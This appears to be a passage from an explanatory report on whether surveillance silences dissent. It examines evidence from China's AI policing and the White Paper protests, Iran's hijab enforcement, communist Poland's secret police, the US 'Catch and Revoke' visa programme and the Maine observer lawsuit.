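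This is the best available evidence that police AI reduces unrest in China, but it is not overwhelming. The main estimate is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level in two of its four versions. Only about a quarter of the recorded events were protests, and the rest were demands and threats, such as calls for a change of leadership or threats of a boycott. Beraja and colleagues do not conclude that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

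The reduction in unrest could come from either real or perceived capability. Police may have identified protesters and stopped them from organising again, or people may have stayed at home because they expected the police to recognise them. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest, which favours real capability. Residents can see cameras but not the software behind them, so if the sight of surveillance were enough to frighten people, cameras should have had some effect without the software. But residents may have heard about the software from local news or from neighbours whom the police had caught, so fear could still explain part of the reduction.

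### The White Paper protests

In October 2022 a protester on a Beijing bridge hung banners that called the country's leader a dictator. The next month, people in several cities demonstrated against nearly three years of strict COVID controls, and some also called for political change. Many held up blank sheets of paper, which gave the protests their name. The authorities failed to prevent the protests even though China had one of the world's most extensive surveillance systems, the health code, and years of practice at restricting movement.

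The failure was mainly one of interpretation. Anger about lockdowns was too widespread to distinguish future protesters from millions of other frustrated people, and a blank sheet of paper contains no forbidden words to detect. In Truex's interview, Roberts describes the political scientist Eddie Yang's argument that self-censorship can cause such failures. Frightened people avoid sensitive subjects, so the government has few examples of dissent for training its software. When a crisis leads people to speak openly, they use language that was not in the training data. If this is right, silencing people very effectively also makes automated monitoring worse when the government most needs it.

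The decision rule suggests why people who had long been quiet might join in. Anger at the lockdowns raised the value of speaking, and seeing others in the street made success look more likely. A large crowd also makes each person think punishment is less likely, because the police cannot arrest everyone at once.

The police could act later, however. On 7 December the government lifted many of its COVID restrictions, but Anastasopoulos and Lian report that the authorities still detained or pressured some participants. Protesters in Beijing told reporters from CNN and the *New York Times* that police had phoned them within days because their phones had been detected near a demonstration. A phone registered in its owner's name can identify a protester even if a mask hides their face from cameras. The protesters' accounts fit what officers in the southern city had told Chen and Zhan that autumn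 about preferring location data.

Finding participants after a protest is much easier than predicting who will protest. The police know the time and place, so they can start with the few thousand phones nearby instead of the whole population. If 2,000 of 5,000 phones near a march belonged to marchers, a list of all 5,000 would be 40% correct, compared with 1% in the earlier example at the low threshold. Officers could then rule out many residents and passers-by with a phone call.

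Nobody outside the security services knows how many participants the police identified. Press accounts probably make the search look more complete than it was, because participants who received a call had more to tell reporters than those the police never found. The authorities also suppressed public discussion of the protests, which made it harder for people in China to learn how many marchers the police never contacted.

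## Surveillance that failed to silence: Iran and communist Poland

Chinese police found some of the White Paper protesters by checking whose phones had been near the protests. Iranian police can see who is breaking the country's dress law without phone data. Women who refuse to wear the hijab, or headscarf, walk past cameras and officers every day, although officials have warned them for years that the state is watching.

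Appearing in public without a hijab is a crime in Iran, so a woman who covers her hair out of fear does not show a chilling effect in the strict sense. But many women uncover their hair in protest, and their choices show whether announced surveillance changes behaviour. Their defiance spread after Mahsa Amini, a 22-year-old Kurdish woman whom the police had arrested for allegedly improper dress, died in custody on 16 September 2022. Nationwide demonstrations followed under the slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom", and security forces crushed them. The UN Human Rights Council then set up a fact-finding mission, which interviewed 287 victims, witnesses and others, although Iran did not let it into the country.

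### What Iranian officials announced and what they used

Shortly before Amini's death, the head of Iran's state body for promoting virtue said the government planned to use face recognition on public transport to find women who broke the dress rules. In April 2023 the police announced "smart" cameras in public places for the same purpose. The table compares these and later announcements with the evidence in the UN Human Rights Council's *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2025) and its shorter *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2025).

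| Method | What officials or state media announced | What the mission found |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | Plans for public transport (2022) and "smart" cameras (2023) | Reports that AI identified women on streets and in cars, and that one Tehran university installed new software at its gate |
| Phones | An MP's plan to text warnings to unveiled women and cut off the lines of those who ignored them (March 2023) | Copies of warning texts; several journalists and activists lost their phone lines in September 2024 |
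| Number plates | Traffic police would help to enforce the hijab (August 2024) | A copy of a reporting app, and a driver whose plate a camera had caught before the police took her car |
| Drones | Footage of drones checking women on the island of Kish (May 2024) | Press reports of drones at Kish and at the Tehran book fair |

The evidence is strongest for cars. The mission obtained a copy of Nazer, an app through which police and vetted civilians report unveiled women in vehicles. The user enters the place, date, time and number plate. The system flags the car to the police and immediately texts its registered owner that the police will impound it if she ignores the warning. In September 2024 an update extended the app to taxis, ambulances and public transport.

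This system needs little AI. A human observer checks whether a woman's hair is covered, and the number plate leads to the registered owner's name and phone number. The system's main weakness is identification, because the registered owner may not be the woman in the car.

The mission had much less evidence for face recognition, and it qualified its claim about the university gate with "reportedly". Even if that software worked well, it only had to recognise people from one university. Some women received warnings after strangers photographed them, so the police had some way of identifying pedestrians. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, describes one possible way, which is to combine camera footage with signals from phones and contactless identity cards. That could identify a woman without recognising her face, but it is unclear how often the police used it.

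When the mission presented its findings, its member Shaheen Sardar Ali called surveillance through apps, drones and face recognition "very far-reaching and highly intrusive", according to Al-Monitor (2025). That description fits the apps, but the mission's written findings do not establish that cameras were recognising women's faces all over Iran, as her words might suggest.

### Penalties and defiance

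In April 2024 Iran's police launched the Noor plan, which sent officers into streets, parks and metro stations across the country. The human rights group HRANA estimated that the authorities acted against 30,629 women over the hijab that year and arrested at least 644 of them, 618 under the Noor plan.

Nobody has counted the women who went unveiled. If 3 million did so at some point in 2024, roughly one in ten of Iran's adult women, the authorities acted against about 1% of them and arrested about one in 4,700. HRANA must have missed some cases, so the real risk was higher. Still, a woman who saw many others bareheaded could reasonably conclude that the police would probably leave her alone.

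Losing a car was a more common penalty than arrest. In June 2024 the police announced that they had released 8,000 vehicles impounded over hijab violations. Women described waiting for hours at police stations to recover their cars, sometimes alongside hundreds of others. On a highway near Tehran, police stopped one woman whose car had several violations on record, took the car and left her and her family there.

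Courts usually imposed fines, but officers beat some women during arrests, and one needed medical treatment. In November 2024 the authorities lashed Roshnak Alishah 14 times after she posted a video of herself, with her hair uncovered, confronting a man who had assaulted her.

Women had started going unveiled in large numbers well before the Noor plan. In NPR's *Women across Iran are refusing to wear headscarves* (2023), a reporter found many women in public without headscarves, despite posters in malls, restaurants and rest stops with instructions to cover up. The mission later received information that many women and teenage girls had stopped wearing the hijab in Tehran and two other provinces. But the Noor plan did frighten people, and the extra police kept some women in more traditional communities from going out at all.

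Parliament also passed a harsher law, with prison terms of up to 10 years and fines of up to $12,000. In December 2024 the Supreme National Security Council suspended it, citing the risk of renewed unrest, according to Truthdig's *In Defiance of the Law, Iranian Women Shed the Hijab*.

Enforcement weakened further after Iran's 12-day war with Israel in June 2025. DW's *Iranian women unveiled* (2025) reported that by December the morality police had disappeared from the streets and the warning texts had stopped. A second war, with the United States and Israel, began in February 2026. In June a Tehran resident said she had not seen a patrol "in a very long time", according to RFE/RL's *Where Did Iran's Hijab Police Go?* Change was slower outside Tehran. In April a woman in Isfahan said she had a court summons over the hijab and officials were closing cafés again, according to SpaceWar.

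The years before mid-2025 are therefore the better test of whether surveillance silences people, because women who went bareheaded in 2024 did so while the authorities were texting warnings and impounding cars. By early 2026, women may have gone bareheaded because they had noticed that the state had relaxed enforcement.

The lull may not last. Karimi and Lister (2026) reported in August, in *Iranian women defy efforts by hardliners to enforce wearing of hijab*, that defiance was widespread and the authorities seemed wary of a crackdown. "They still don't dare say anything to people on the street," a Tehran woman in her sixties told Karimi and Lister. But officials had closed at least seven cafés and restaurants in the capital on a single day in July. Closing a café takes less effort than tracking down its customers, because it has a fixed address and an owner with money to lose. In June a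 court had also sentenced the singer Parastoo Ahmadi and eight colleagues to 74 lashes each over a concert she livestreamed with her hair uncovered.

The morality police were also returning, and Tehran was getting a new "moral security" court, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran tightens monitoring of hijab compliance, social media in Tehran court*. The head of the judiciary demanded a crackdown in September.

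### A model of why authorities hold back

Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, built a mathematical model that suggests why a government might hesitate when many people defy it. Each person in the model would like to express some level of dissent between 0 and 1. Each also has a level of boldness, which measures how much they value acting as they wish compared with avoiding punishment. The authority chooses its tolerance (how much dissent it ignores), its surveillance and the severity of its punishments. Stronger dissent is easier to notice:

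chance of being noticed = surveillance + (1 − surveillance) × dissent expressed

The model extends the decision rule V > p × C by letting people choose how much to say as well as whether to speak. Suppose tolerance is 0.2, surveillance is 0.3 and every punishment has a severity of 1. A woman with a boldness of 2 wants to express 0.6. Her loss from holding back to the tolerated 0.2 would be 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. If she expresses the full 0.6, the probability that the authority notices is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. Her expected punishment is therefore 0.72, less than her loss from holding back, so she speaks. If severity doubles, the expected punishment rises to 1.44 and she holds back.

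The pattern changes when the punishment grows with the offence. People with mild views may then say what they think, because the authority is less likely to notice them and will punish them only lightly, while those with stronger views tone theirs down.

The authority wants to reduce dissent while limiting how much it punishes, and it combines the two in a score that it tries to lower. In each round it makes a small random change to its tolerance, surveillance or severity, and keeps the change only if the score falls. This is why early boldness matters. Suppose 100 people each express dissent of 0.5, which gives a score of 50. The authority tries punishing each of them by 0.1. If everyone carries on, the score rises to 50 + 10 = 60, so it drops the punishment. If 30 people fall silent, the score falls to 35 + 7 = 42, so it keeps the punishment and has fewer people left to punish when it tries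 something harsher.

Daymude and colleagues simulated populations of 100,000. In one run, the authority gradually came to tolerate all dissent, then reversed course and had silenced nearly everyone by round 5,000. When people were much bolder and wanted a moderate amount of dissent, the authority almost never managed to suppress them within 10,000 rounds, which is at least 27 years because each round represents days to weeks. But an authority that tolerated nothing, saw everything and credibly threatened a severe enough punishment would silence even the boldest people, without having to punish anyone.

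Daymude and colleagues chose the model's numbers themselves instead of taking them from data on how people behave. They use real events, such as the fall in Wikipedia traffic after the Snowden disclosures, to illustrate it, but they do not test the model against those events.

Iran's suspension of the hijab law fits the idea that mass defiance makes punishment too great a burden on the government, but war and economic crisis also gave the government reasons to avoid a confrontation. The simulated authority also moves in small steps, whereas a real one can turn to extreme violence within days. When protests over living costs became a challenge to the regime in January 2026, security forces killed thousands of people. One human rights group counted more than 7,000 deaths, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026). Iranian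 leaders were evidently willing to accept severe consequences to stop some kinds of dissent, but not to make every woman cover her hair.

### The Polish secret police

Evidence from communist Poland suggests that being watched can make people angrier, a possibility the model excludes by keeping each person's boldness fixed. Researchers used declassified records to count the secret police officers in each of the 297 municipalities of Upper Silesia, in southern Poland, from 1945 to 1989. They compared these numbers with two kinds of resistance.

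The first was open protest, measured by 276 strikes between 1980 and 1986 linked to Solidarność (Solidarity), the country's first independent trade union under communism. The second was sabotage, which here means quietly withholding effort. The state made people do unpaid "voluntary" work on some Saturdays, and many signed the attendance list but did little. The researchers therefore treated low output per person on these days from 1975 to 1979 as a sign of sabotage.

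Each additional officer was associated with 0.09 standard deviations more protest and 0.07 less sabotage. The estimate for protest rose to 0.16 when the researchers compared each municipality with itself over time and accounted for region-wide changes.

These figures alone don't show that surveillance caused protest, because the police may have sent more officers to places where they expected trouble. The researchers needed an instrumental variable, something that increased surveillance in some towns for reasons unrelated to local unrest, and they used Catholic priests. In the regime's early years, the secret police pressured some priests into spying, often by exploiting compromising information about them. These priests helped recruit other informers, partly by passing on what parishioners had told them in confession.

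The Church, which opposed the regime, had appointed most of the priests before this programme began, usually to fill vacancies. Whether a town had a priest whom the police could turn into a spy was therefore largely a matter of chance. In support of this, neither an 1871 census nor records of unrest before 1949 predicted which towns had such a priest. The researchers estimated how many more officers a town had if its priest had become a spy. The extra surveillance predicted in this way was associated with more strikes decades later, and with less sabotage.

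The method also assumes that corrupted priests affected later resistance only by increasing surveillance. If people had found out about a priest's betrayal, it could have turned the parish against the regime directly. The researchers consider this unlikely because the priests spied in secret and the strikes came about 30 years later.

The sabotage result is weaker. The researchers could not compare each municipality with itself over time, because only two would have remained in the sample. They think sabotage fell because protest leaders kept their members disciplined, so that the government could not portray them as idlers or vandals and use force. There is good evidence that Solidarność did this, but the union was founded in 1980, after the sabotage data end. Either discipline in earlier opposition groups or fear of the police would have to explain the result.

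### Anger and proof of loyalty

To find out why surveillance led to protest, the researchers analysed 62 testimonies by dissidents and conducted 20 interviews. The emotion word most closely linked to surveillance in the testimonies was *wściekły*, Polish for "furious". The writer Leopold Tyrmand described feeling crushed and full of anger after learning that the secret police had been watching him. He also wrote that it was "highly mobilizing" to know that an officer had a thick file on him.

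The testimonies probably overstate how common anger was, because they come from people who became dissidents. People frightened by surveillance into living quietly would have been less likely to leave testimonies. Even these testimonies describe fear. One activist recalled that many people were too scared to read the underground press, and friends of another said he stopped working for the union after his first encounters with the secret police.

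The second explanation is that people protested to prove that they were not informers. In 1977 Kazimierz Świtoń joined a Catholic society in Katowice that hosted an opposition group, whose members suspected him of working for the police. They asked him to take part in a public hunger strike, and accepted him once he agreed. A new union leader at the Katowice steelworks faced similar rumours, so he publicly demanded that the Communist Party's managers resign. In the decision rule, suspicion raised V because defying the state also earned people their colleagues' trust.

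Suspicion had nearly the opposite effect on the activists in Zimbabwe, who withdrew into small circles and gave up on large demonstrations. Solidarność may explain part of the difference. In 1981 about 26% of Poles belonged to it, so a person who wanted to prove their loyalty had a large, open movement to join. Some students in Katowice went further and put their names on public notice boards, reasoning that the police would gain little by infiltrating a group that hid nothing. In briefings from the period, the secret police acknowledged that informers at the university had become less useful.

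### When surveillance provokes people

Surveillance can only anger people who notice it. The Polish researchers argue that it provoked protest because it was fairly open, constant and present in every part of life. They expect digital surveillance to provoke less protest, which is consistent with the Chinese students resenting server monitoring less than informers. Iran's system was digital but hard to overlook, since a woman learned of it when she received a text message or lost her car. Nazer also relied on human informers, who might be other drivers.

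People also need a grievance they share with many others. Iran's dress law applies to every woman, and each woman who goes out bareheaded shows the others that they are not alone. Surveillance in Xinjiang was at least as intrusive, but it mainly affected minorities.

Surveillance can also fail to silence people when the state does not carry out its threats, and Iran is the clearest example. Women who went out bareheaded tested the official warnings every time they left home. Most found that nothing happened, so each new announcement gave them less reason to be afraid. In Xinjiang the authorities did carry out their threats. Poland fits this pattern less well, because the regime imposed martial law in December 1981 and interned thousands of Solidarność members. The union still survived underground and won the partly free elections of 1989.

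Many people resisted in both Iran and Poland, so these cases cannot show how often the same conditions end in silence. The Polish researchers also compared countries, using US State Department reports on human rights, and found more protest in those with more surveillance, both in the early 1980s and in 2019. That comparison has no equivalent of the priests, however, and governments may simply watch people more closely when they are already protesting.

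## The US visa programme described as AI screening

On 6 March 2025 the news site Axios reported that the US State Department would use AI to find foreign students who appeared "pro-Hamas" and would revoke their visas. Two days later immigration agents arrested Mahmoud Khalil, who had been a spokesman for pro-Palestinian protesters at Columbia University. More arrests followed within weeks. Foreign students in America had only the news to judge their risk by, whereas Iranian women could learn from daily experience that the police would probably leave them alone.

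The State Department called its programme "Catch and Revoke". Once the department revokes a student's visa, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) can arrest and deport the student. Khalil was a permanent resident, so Secretary of State Marco Rubio instead used a law that lets the secretary declare people deportable if their presence could seriously harm foreign policy. Officials had used that law only a handful of times before 2025, according to *Findings of Fact and Rulings of Law* (Young, 2025), a federal judge's ruling after a trial about the arrests.

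### What officials said

The name came from a cable that Rubio sent to more than 200 diplomatic posts on 28 February 2025. In it, he told consular officers to "vigilantly monitor the activities of aliens" through the government's law enforcement systems, and generally to revoke the visa of anyone they caught misusing it. Young's account of the cable does not mention AI.

The description of the programme as AI screening came largely from the press. Axios described "AI-assisted reviews" of tens of thousands of student visa holders' accounts. In April, NBC News reported that a DHS task force was searching the social media histories of an estimated 1.5 million foreign students. The labour unions UAW, CWA and AFT quote both reports in a later lawsuit (*Supplemented Amended Complaint*, 2026).

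Officials often threatened to find and punish people without mentioning how they would do it. In January 2025 the White House told foreigners who joined "pro-jihadist protests" that "we will find you, and we will deport you". When a reporter asked Rubio in March about 300 revoked visas, he said the number might be higher and added, "Every time I find one of these lunatics, I take away their visa." He said the next day that most student visas were safe, but in April the immigration service posted that "EVERYONE should be on notice".

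### How the government chose the students

The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association sued over the arrests. The July 2025 trial in *AAUP v. Rubio* showed in detail how DHS had chosen whom to investigate.

In early March, DHS leaders told Peter Hatch, a senior intelligence official at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), to review the people named on Canary Mission, a secretive website he had not heard of before. The site had profiles of more than 5,000 people it accused of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews. Other names came from the pro-Israel group Betar and from senior officials.

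Hatch's ordinary units could not review so many names quickly, so ICE assembled a "Tiger Team" of analysts from units that worked on subjects such as counterterrorism and global trade. The team wrote reports on fewer than 5% of the people it reviewed, and between 100 and 200 reports on the student protests in all. Another ICE official, Andre Watson, decided which cases to send to the State Department. He testified that he had sent every case he received under the new programme, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, whose lawyers represented the professors.

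Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish graduate student at Tufts University, lost her visa on little evidence. ICE's report on her included a Canary Mission profile and an article she had co-written for the student newspaper, which urged the university to sell its investments in companies with ties to Israel. A State Department memo noted that ICE had provided no evidence of antisemitic activity or public support for terrorism, but an official revoked her visa the same day. Four days later, plain-clothes agents arrested her on a street near Boston, in front of a security camera.

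Canary Mission had already done much of the collecting and identifying. Human analysts did the interpreting, which the government did much less well than acting on the reports that resulted. Hatch's office had no definition of what counted as supporting a terrorist organisation. The reports repeated Canary Mission's allegations without checking them, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, which has published a list of the documents.

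The size of the job also casts doubt on the AI description. Hatch said a small number of analysts might have needed six months to review 5,000 names. With software that could reliably judge tens of thousands of accounts, ICE would have had little reason to take analysts away from counterterrorism. Hatch declined to describe some of the analysts' methods in detail, so they may still have used software to find posts.

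### What the trial did not settle

The trial concerned student protesters, but the State Department was also revoking other visas. In March, Rubio spoke of about 300 revocations or more, while ICE wrote at most about 200 reports on the protests. If both figures are right, at least 100 revocations did not start with those reports. They could have come from consular checks, criminal records or software, and the trial evidence does not show which. Rubio was speaking loosely, so the gap may be smaller.

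The agencies were buying monitoring tools. ICE justified buying software from the company Penlink by writing that it could find patterns and link people in ways that "would not be feasible through manual searches alone". In April 2025 the software company Palantir received $30 million to build ImmigrationOS, a platform for ICE, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Unions challenge alleged government surveillance program targeting noncitizens*. The unions also cite a 2023 press report about a DHS tool for detecting "sentiment and emotion" in online posts.

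Like the Chinese police's face recognition contracts, these purchases show what the agencies wanted but not how well the tools worked. They also don't link any tool to a particular student who lost a visa. The Intercept's *Unions Sue to Stop AI Surveillance Powering Trump's "Catch and Revoke" Deportation* reported in October 2025 that the government had repeatedly said it used AI to vet visa holders, but that the exact tools it used were still unknown.

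One well-documented kind of screening needs no AI. Since June 2025, consular officers have had to check the social media of everyone who applies for a student or exchange visa, including students already in the country who need a new visa to return from abroad. In December, the State Department extended the checks to skilled workers applying for H-1B visas. The unions say that applicants must make their profiles public and that officers count a refusal against them. An officer who has an applicant's name and public profile can easily find the posts and knows who wrote them, so the officer only needs to decide what they mean.

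### The rulings on chilled speech

On 30 September 2025 Young ruled that foreigners living lawfully in the United States have the same right to free speech as citizens. He also found that Rubio and Kristi Noem, the Secretary of Homeland Security, had intentionally chilled the speech of the associations' noncitizen members. In his view, the evidence met a higher standard of proof than civil cases normally require.

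Much of that evidence came from professors. One had drafted an opinion article critical of the Trump administration but, after seeing the video of Öztürk's arrest, did not publish it. Another called the arrest "the turning point". He stopped attending protests and signing public letters, and cancelled a trip abroad to see his terminally ill brother. The AAUP's general counsel said that noncitizens who had been very active in meetings now stayed away or kept their cameras off.

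These witnesses said their silence began with the arrests, which suggests that they feared what they had seen happen to Öztürk more than any software. But the associations chose them for a case about deportation, so the lawyers had much more reason to ask about arrests than about AI.

In January 2026 Young ordered a limited remedy. If the government changes the immigration status of a noncitizen who belonged to one of the two associations, a court must presume retaliation unless the government shows otherwise. The case then went to the federal appeals court in Boston, where the government filed the *Government's Response and Reply* (2026) on 29 October.

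A second judge reached a similar conclusion in August 2026, in a case brought by Stanford University's student newspaper. Noël Wise, a federal judge in California, found that the government was unconstitutionally silencing critics of Israel and others, according to the Associated Press article *Trump cannot deport students for criticizing Israel, judge rules* (2026).

Prominent protesters still risk deportation, however. On 4 December 2026 the Justice Department's Board of Immigration Appeals ordered the deportation of Mohsen Mahdawi, a permanent resident who helped lead protests at Columbia. It held that deporting him for lawful speech would not violate the First Amendment, according to the ACLU's *Mohsen Mahdawi Appeals Deportation Order Based on Lawful Speech* (2026). He has appealed, and the government cannot deport him until the appeal is decided.

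### The unions' survey

In October 2025 the United Auto Workers (UAW), the Communications Workers of America (CWA) and the American Federation of Teachers challenged the surveillance in *UAW v. State Department*. Their evidence includes surveys of their own members. Of 770 UAW respondents who had heard of the surveillance, 61% said they had changed their behaviour because of it. Among noncitizens in that group, 84% said so.

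The CWA's figures were much lower, at over 30% of aware respondents and over 40% of noncitizens, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that represents the unions. Respondents described deleting posts or whole accounts and avoiding rallies. Criticism of the Trump administration was the subject on which they had most often changed their social media activity. One member did not report stolen wages for fear of drawing attention.

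The answers show that many union members were afraid, but the percentages cannot be applied to all foreign academics, or even to the whole union. The 770 respondents were 0.6% of the UAW's roughly 120,000 members in higher education, and EFF gave no response rate when it announced the results. People whom the programme had frightened may have been more likely to answer. If 20% of members had changed their behaviour, and they were six times as likely to respond as the others, 60% of respondents would report a change. The survey could also have undercounted changes, because frightened people may not want to tell even a union what they have deleted.

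Leaving out people who had not heard of the programme probably raised the figures too, since those who worry about surveillance are more likely to follow news about it. The overall figure also depends on the mix of citizens and noncitizens. If 40% of the citizens had changed their behaviour, noncitizens would have to make up nearly half of the 770 for the overall figure to be 61%. The UAW does not record its members' citizenship, so nobody can check whether that share matches its membership.

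The government asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the unions had no standing to sue. On 1 October 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused and ordered the government to answer the complaint by 16 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket. He has not yet decided whether the programme works as the unions allege. If the case continues, the unions may be able to obtain records of which tools the agencies used.

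### Belief in AI or fear of arrest

The survey cannot show how much of the silence came from a belief that AI was being used. According to EFF's summary, the survey question was about the administration's "ideological online surveillance program", so respondents could have been thinking of software, human analysts, Öztürk's arrest or all of these. Timing does little to distinguish these causes, because the Axios report and Khalil's arrest were only two days apart.

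The two causes may also have worked together. In the decision rule, belief in AI screening mainly raises p, because students who were never prominent may think software will find them anyway. The arrests also raise p, and they raise C because students learned they could be detained as well as lose their visas. Suppose speaking is worth 10 to a student. This table shows the expected loss from speaking, with invented figures.

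| | Believes officials search by hand (p = 0.1%) | Believes AI reads every account (p = 0.4%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Expects to lose the visa (C = 2,000)** | 2, so speaks | 8, so speaks |
| **Expects arrest and detention (C = 8,000)** | 8, so speaks | 32, so stays silent |

The two changes silence this student only in combination. It makes no sense to attribute half of the silence to AI and half to the arrests, because removing either would end it.

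Describing the programme as AI screening could also have frightened people who were in little danger from the Tiger Team. If all 200 reports concerned people on Canary Mission's list, about 4% of those listed were reported on. Among all 1.5 million foreign students, the rate would be one report for every 7,500. Students who believed that AI was reading every account would not have known that they could judge their risk by checking whether Canary Mission's website had a profile of them.

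The subjects that people avoided are weak evidence of what made them afraid. The students at the centre of the trial had mostly criticised Israel, but union members most often held back criticism of the Trump administration. People therefore feared punishment for more than the kind of speech that led to the best-known arrests. They may have believed that software was monitoring a wide range of speech, but officials' threats against people with "hostile attitudes" toward the country could also explain their fear.

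An experiment could separate the causes better. Researchers could randomly assign noncitizen students to read about AI reviews of social media, Öztürk's arrest, both or neither, then ask whether they would sign a real public letter. If reading both accounts reduced willingness to sign by more than the sum of the separate effects, the causes would be reinforcing each other. A fifth group could read how the Tiger Team actually chose its targets, to test whether accurate information makes people less afraid. But most students have already heard about the arrests, so the experiment would measure only the effect of a reminder, as Karpa's did in Kazakhstan.

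The unions could also compare campuses using the answers they already have. An AI system that read every account would threaten foreign students everywhere about equally, whereas an arrest may frighten people more if they knew the person or walk down the same street. If noncitizens at Columbia and Tufts fell silent much more often than those at similar universities without arrests, that would suggest that the arrests contributed to their silence. A small difference would be harder to interpret, because the video of Öztürk's arrest reached students all over the country.

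## The watchlist threats against observers in Maine

Immigration agents in Maine directly told people who were filming that they were going on a government list, whereas foreign students in the visa cases had to guess from the news how officials chose whom to arrest. The agents' remarks led to a lawsuit, *Hilton v. Noem*, which became *Hilton v. Mullin* after Markwayne Mullin replaced Kristi Noem as Secretary of Homeland Security. The best estimate of what the agents had done changed several times during 2026 as new facts came out.

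### The remarks and the first denials

On 20 January 2026, DHS announced an immigration operation in Maine called "Catch of the Day", with a list of 1,400 people to arrest. Some residents went out to watch and film the agents. This is legal because the federal appeals court for the region protects the right to film officials at work in public, as long as it does not interfere with their duties.

The next day Elinor Hilton filmed an arrest in a Home Depot car park. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine's *Order on Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), Judge John Woodcock recounted that agents filmed her, one from about six inches away, and asked each other which car she had come from. One told her that if she kept coming she would be on a "domestic terrorist watchlist", and then "we're going to come to your house later tonight." When another observer arrived, an agent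 called out, "Take a picture of this guy!"

Two days later Colleen Fagan, a social worker, was filming agents outside some apartments. One agent held a phone up to her face, and a second held one up to her number plate. She asked why they were taking down her information. "Cause we have a nice little database," the second agent said, and told her she was now "considered a domestic terrorist".

The phrase was especially frightening that month. Federal agents in Minneapolis had shot and killed Renee Good, and senior officials had then called her a domestic terrorist, according to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which the non-profit Protect Democracy filed on the observers' behalf. In the decision rule, the label raised both p and C, the cost an observer could expect.

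The "database" remark spread widely online, and *Immigration Officers Sweeping Protestors’ Photos, License Plates and Personal Data* (Wilkins) described social media and the news as "abuzz" with talk of a shadowy database. DHS contradicted the agent, telling reporters that there was "NO database of 'domestic terrorists' run by DHS". At a congressional hearing in February, Todd Lyons, the acting director of ICE, said, "There is no database for protesters." But *ICE denies having a protester database* (Joffe-Block, 2026) cited a CNN report that a DHS official had told some agents in Minneapolis to collect protesters' number plates, identification and images. The agents in Maine were at least not the only ones gathering this kind of information.

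### What the agents' phones could do

Hilton and Fagan sued on 23 February. They described two phone apps that DHS agents use to identify people.

| App | What the plaintiffs say it does | What officials have acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile Fortify, in use since May 2025 | Compares a photograph of a face with about 200 million images in several government databases. DHS keeps each photograph for 15 years, with the location of the encounter | DHS uses face recognition. In June 2026 Mullin said it had used the technology on people gathered outside a detention centre in New Jersey |
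| Mobile Companion, in use since November 2025 | Reads a number plate and shows where cameras have seen the car. Adds addresses, phone numbers, associates and voter registration from data brokers. Can alert agents when a listed car passes a camera | DHS uses number plate readers |

Woodcock assumed the plaintiffs' description was true for their first motion, as judges do at that stage, so his order does not confirm it. If it is right, DHS will keep a photograph that an agent took with Mobile Fortify in January 2026 for 15 years. But there is no public evidence that the agents used either app on Hilton or Fagan. Their lawyers admitted in March that they did not know whether the agents had used government phones or their own.

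Number plates were probably a bigger risk to observers than their faces. If face recognition software wrongly matched only one pair of strangers in 10 million, a search through 200 million images would produce about 20 wrong matches, but a plate leads to one registered owner. The agents asked which car Hilton had come from, which suggests they were relying on her plate at least as much as on her face.

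People in Minnesota and Maine who had followed agents' cars said the agents led them back to their own homes, according to NPR's *A new lawsuit alleges DHS illegally tracked and intimidated observers* (2026). This was stronger evidence that agents could identify observers than a verbal claim to have a database, because an agent who drives to the right house has clearly identified the person following, or at least the car's owner.

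### The "empty threats" defence

Hilton and Fagan asked for a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that applies while a case continues. They wanted the court to stop the government from threatening them again and from collecting or keeping their data in response to their observing.

In March, the government argued in its defence that the agents' remarks were "empty threats" that broke DHS policy. ICE and its investigative branch, Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), had searched their databases and found no entry for either woman. An ICE supervisor wrote that he neither approved nor condoned what the agent had said to Fagan. Jeffrey Barbero, an HSI official, said the agents at Home Depot had felt the observers were encroaching on them and had taken pictures in case they later needed to investigate.

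Woodcock denied the request on 23 March, for four main reasons:

- **No evidence of a database.** The plaintiffs had not shown that the alleged watchlist existed or that they were on it. All they had shown was that some pictures of them remained on agents' phones, partly because the lawsuit required the agents to keep them.
- **No evidence of a policy.** The plaintiffs offered two detailed and credible accounts. In a similar case in Los Angeles, a court had inferred an unofficial policy from nearly 50.
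- **No proof that it would happen again.** DHS had told its agents not to make such remarks, and the plaintiffs had not shown that agents were likely to ignore the instruction.
- **An order that was too vague.** Agents would have had to predict what the court would count as peaceful observation. They would also have had to recognise Hilton and Fagan in order to leave their data alone.

The judge also noticed that the government's lawyers had been "careful not to affirmatively assert" that no database of protesters and observers existed, and had said only that these two women were not in one.

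A search that found no records on two people is weak evidence about everyone else. If each observer agents filmed had an independent 20% chance of having a record created, the chance of finding no record on either Hilton or Fagan would have been 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. If each had a 50% chance, it would have been 25%. In March, the evidence supported the government's account of the two plaintiffs but left open whether agents were keeping records on others.

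### When a chill counts as an injury

Under *Laird v. Tatum* and *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, US courts do not count fear of surveillance alone as an injury. *Clapper* required a threatened harm to be "certainly impending" and treated the plaintiffs' precautions as burdens they had imposed on themselves. By this reasoning, a person who stays silent because they fear surveillance cannot use that silence to prove an injury.

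Woodcock relied on *Clapper* and on *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), a case that does not involve ICE's Todd Lyons. Police had choked a man during a traffic stop. That past harm could support a claim for money, but the Supreme Court held that he could not get an order against chokeholds unless he showed that the police were likely to choke him again.

This explains why the plaintiffs' fear made little difference in March. Their lawyer told the court that they had passed up opportunities to observe agents, but put no evidence of this in the record. Woodcock added that "subjective apprehensions" would not have been enough anyway.

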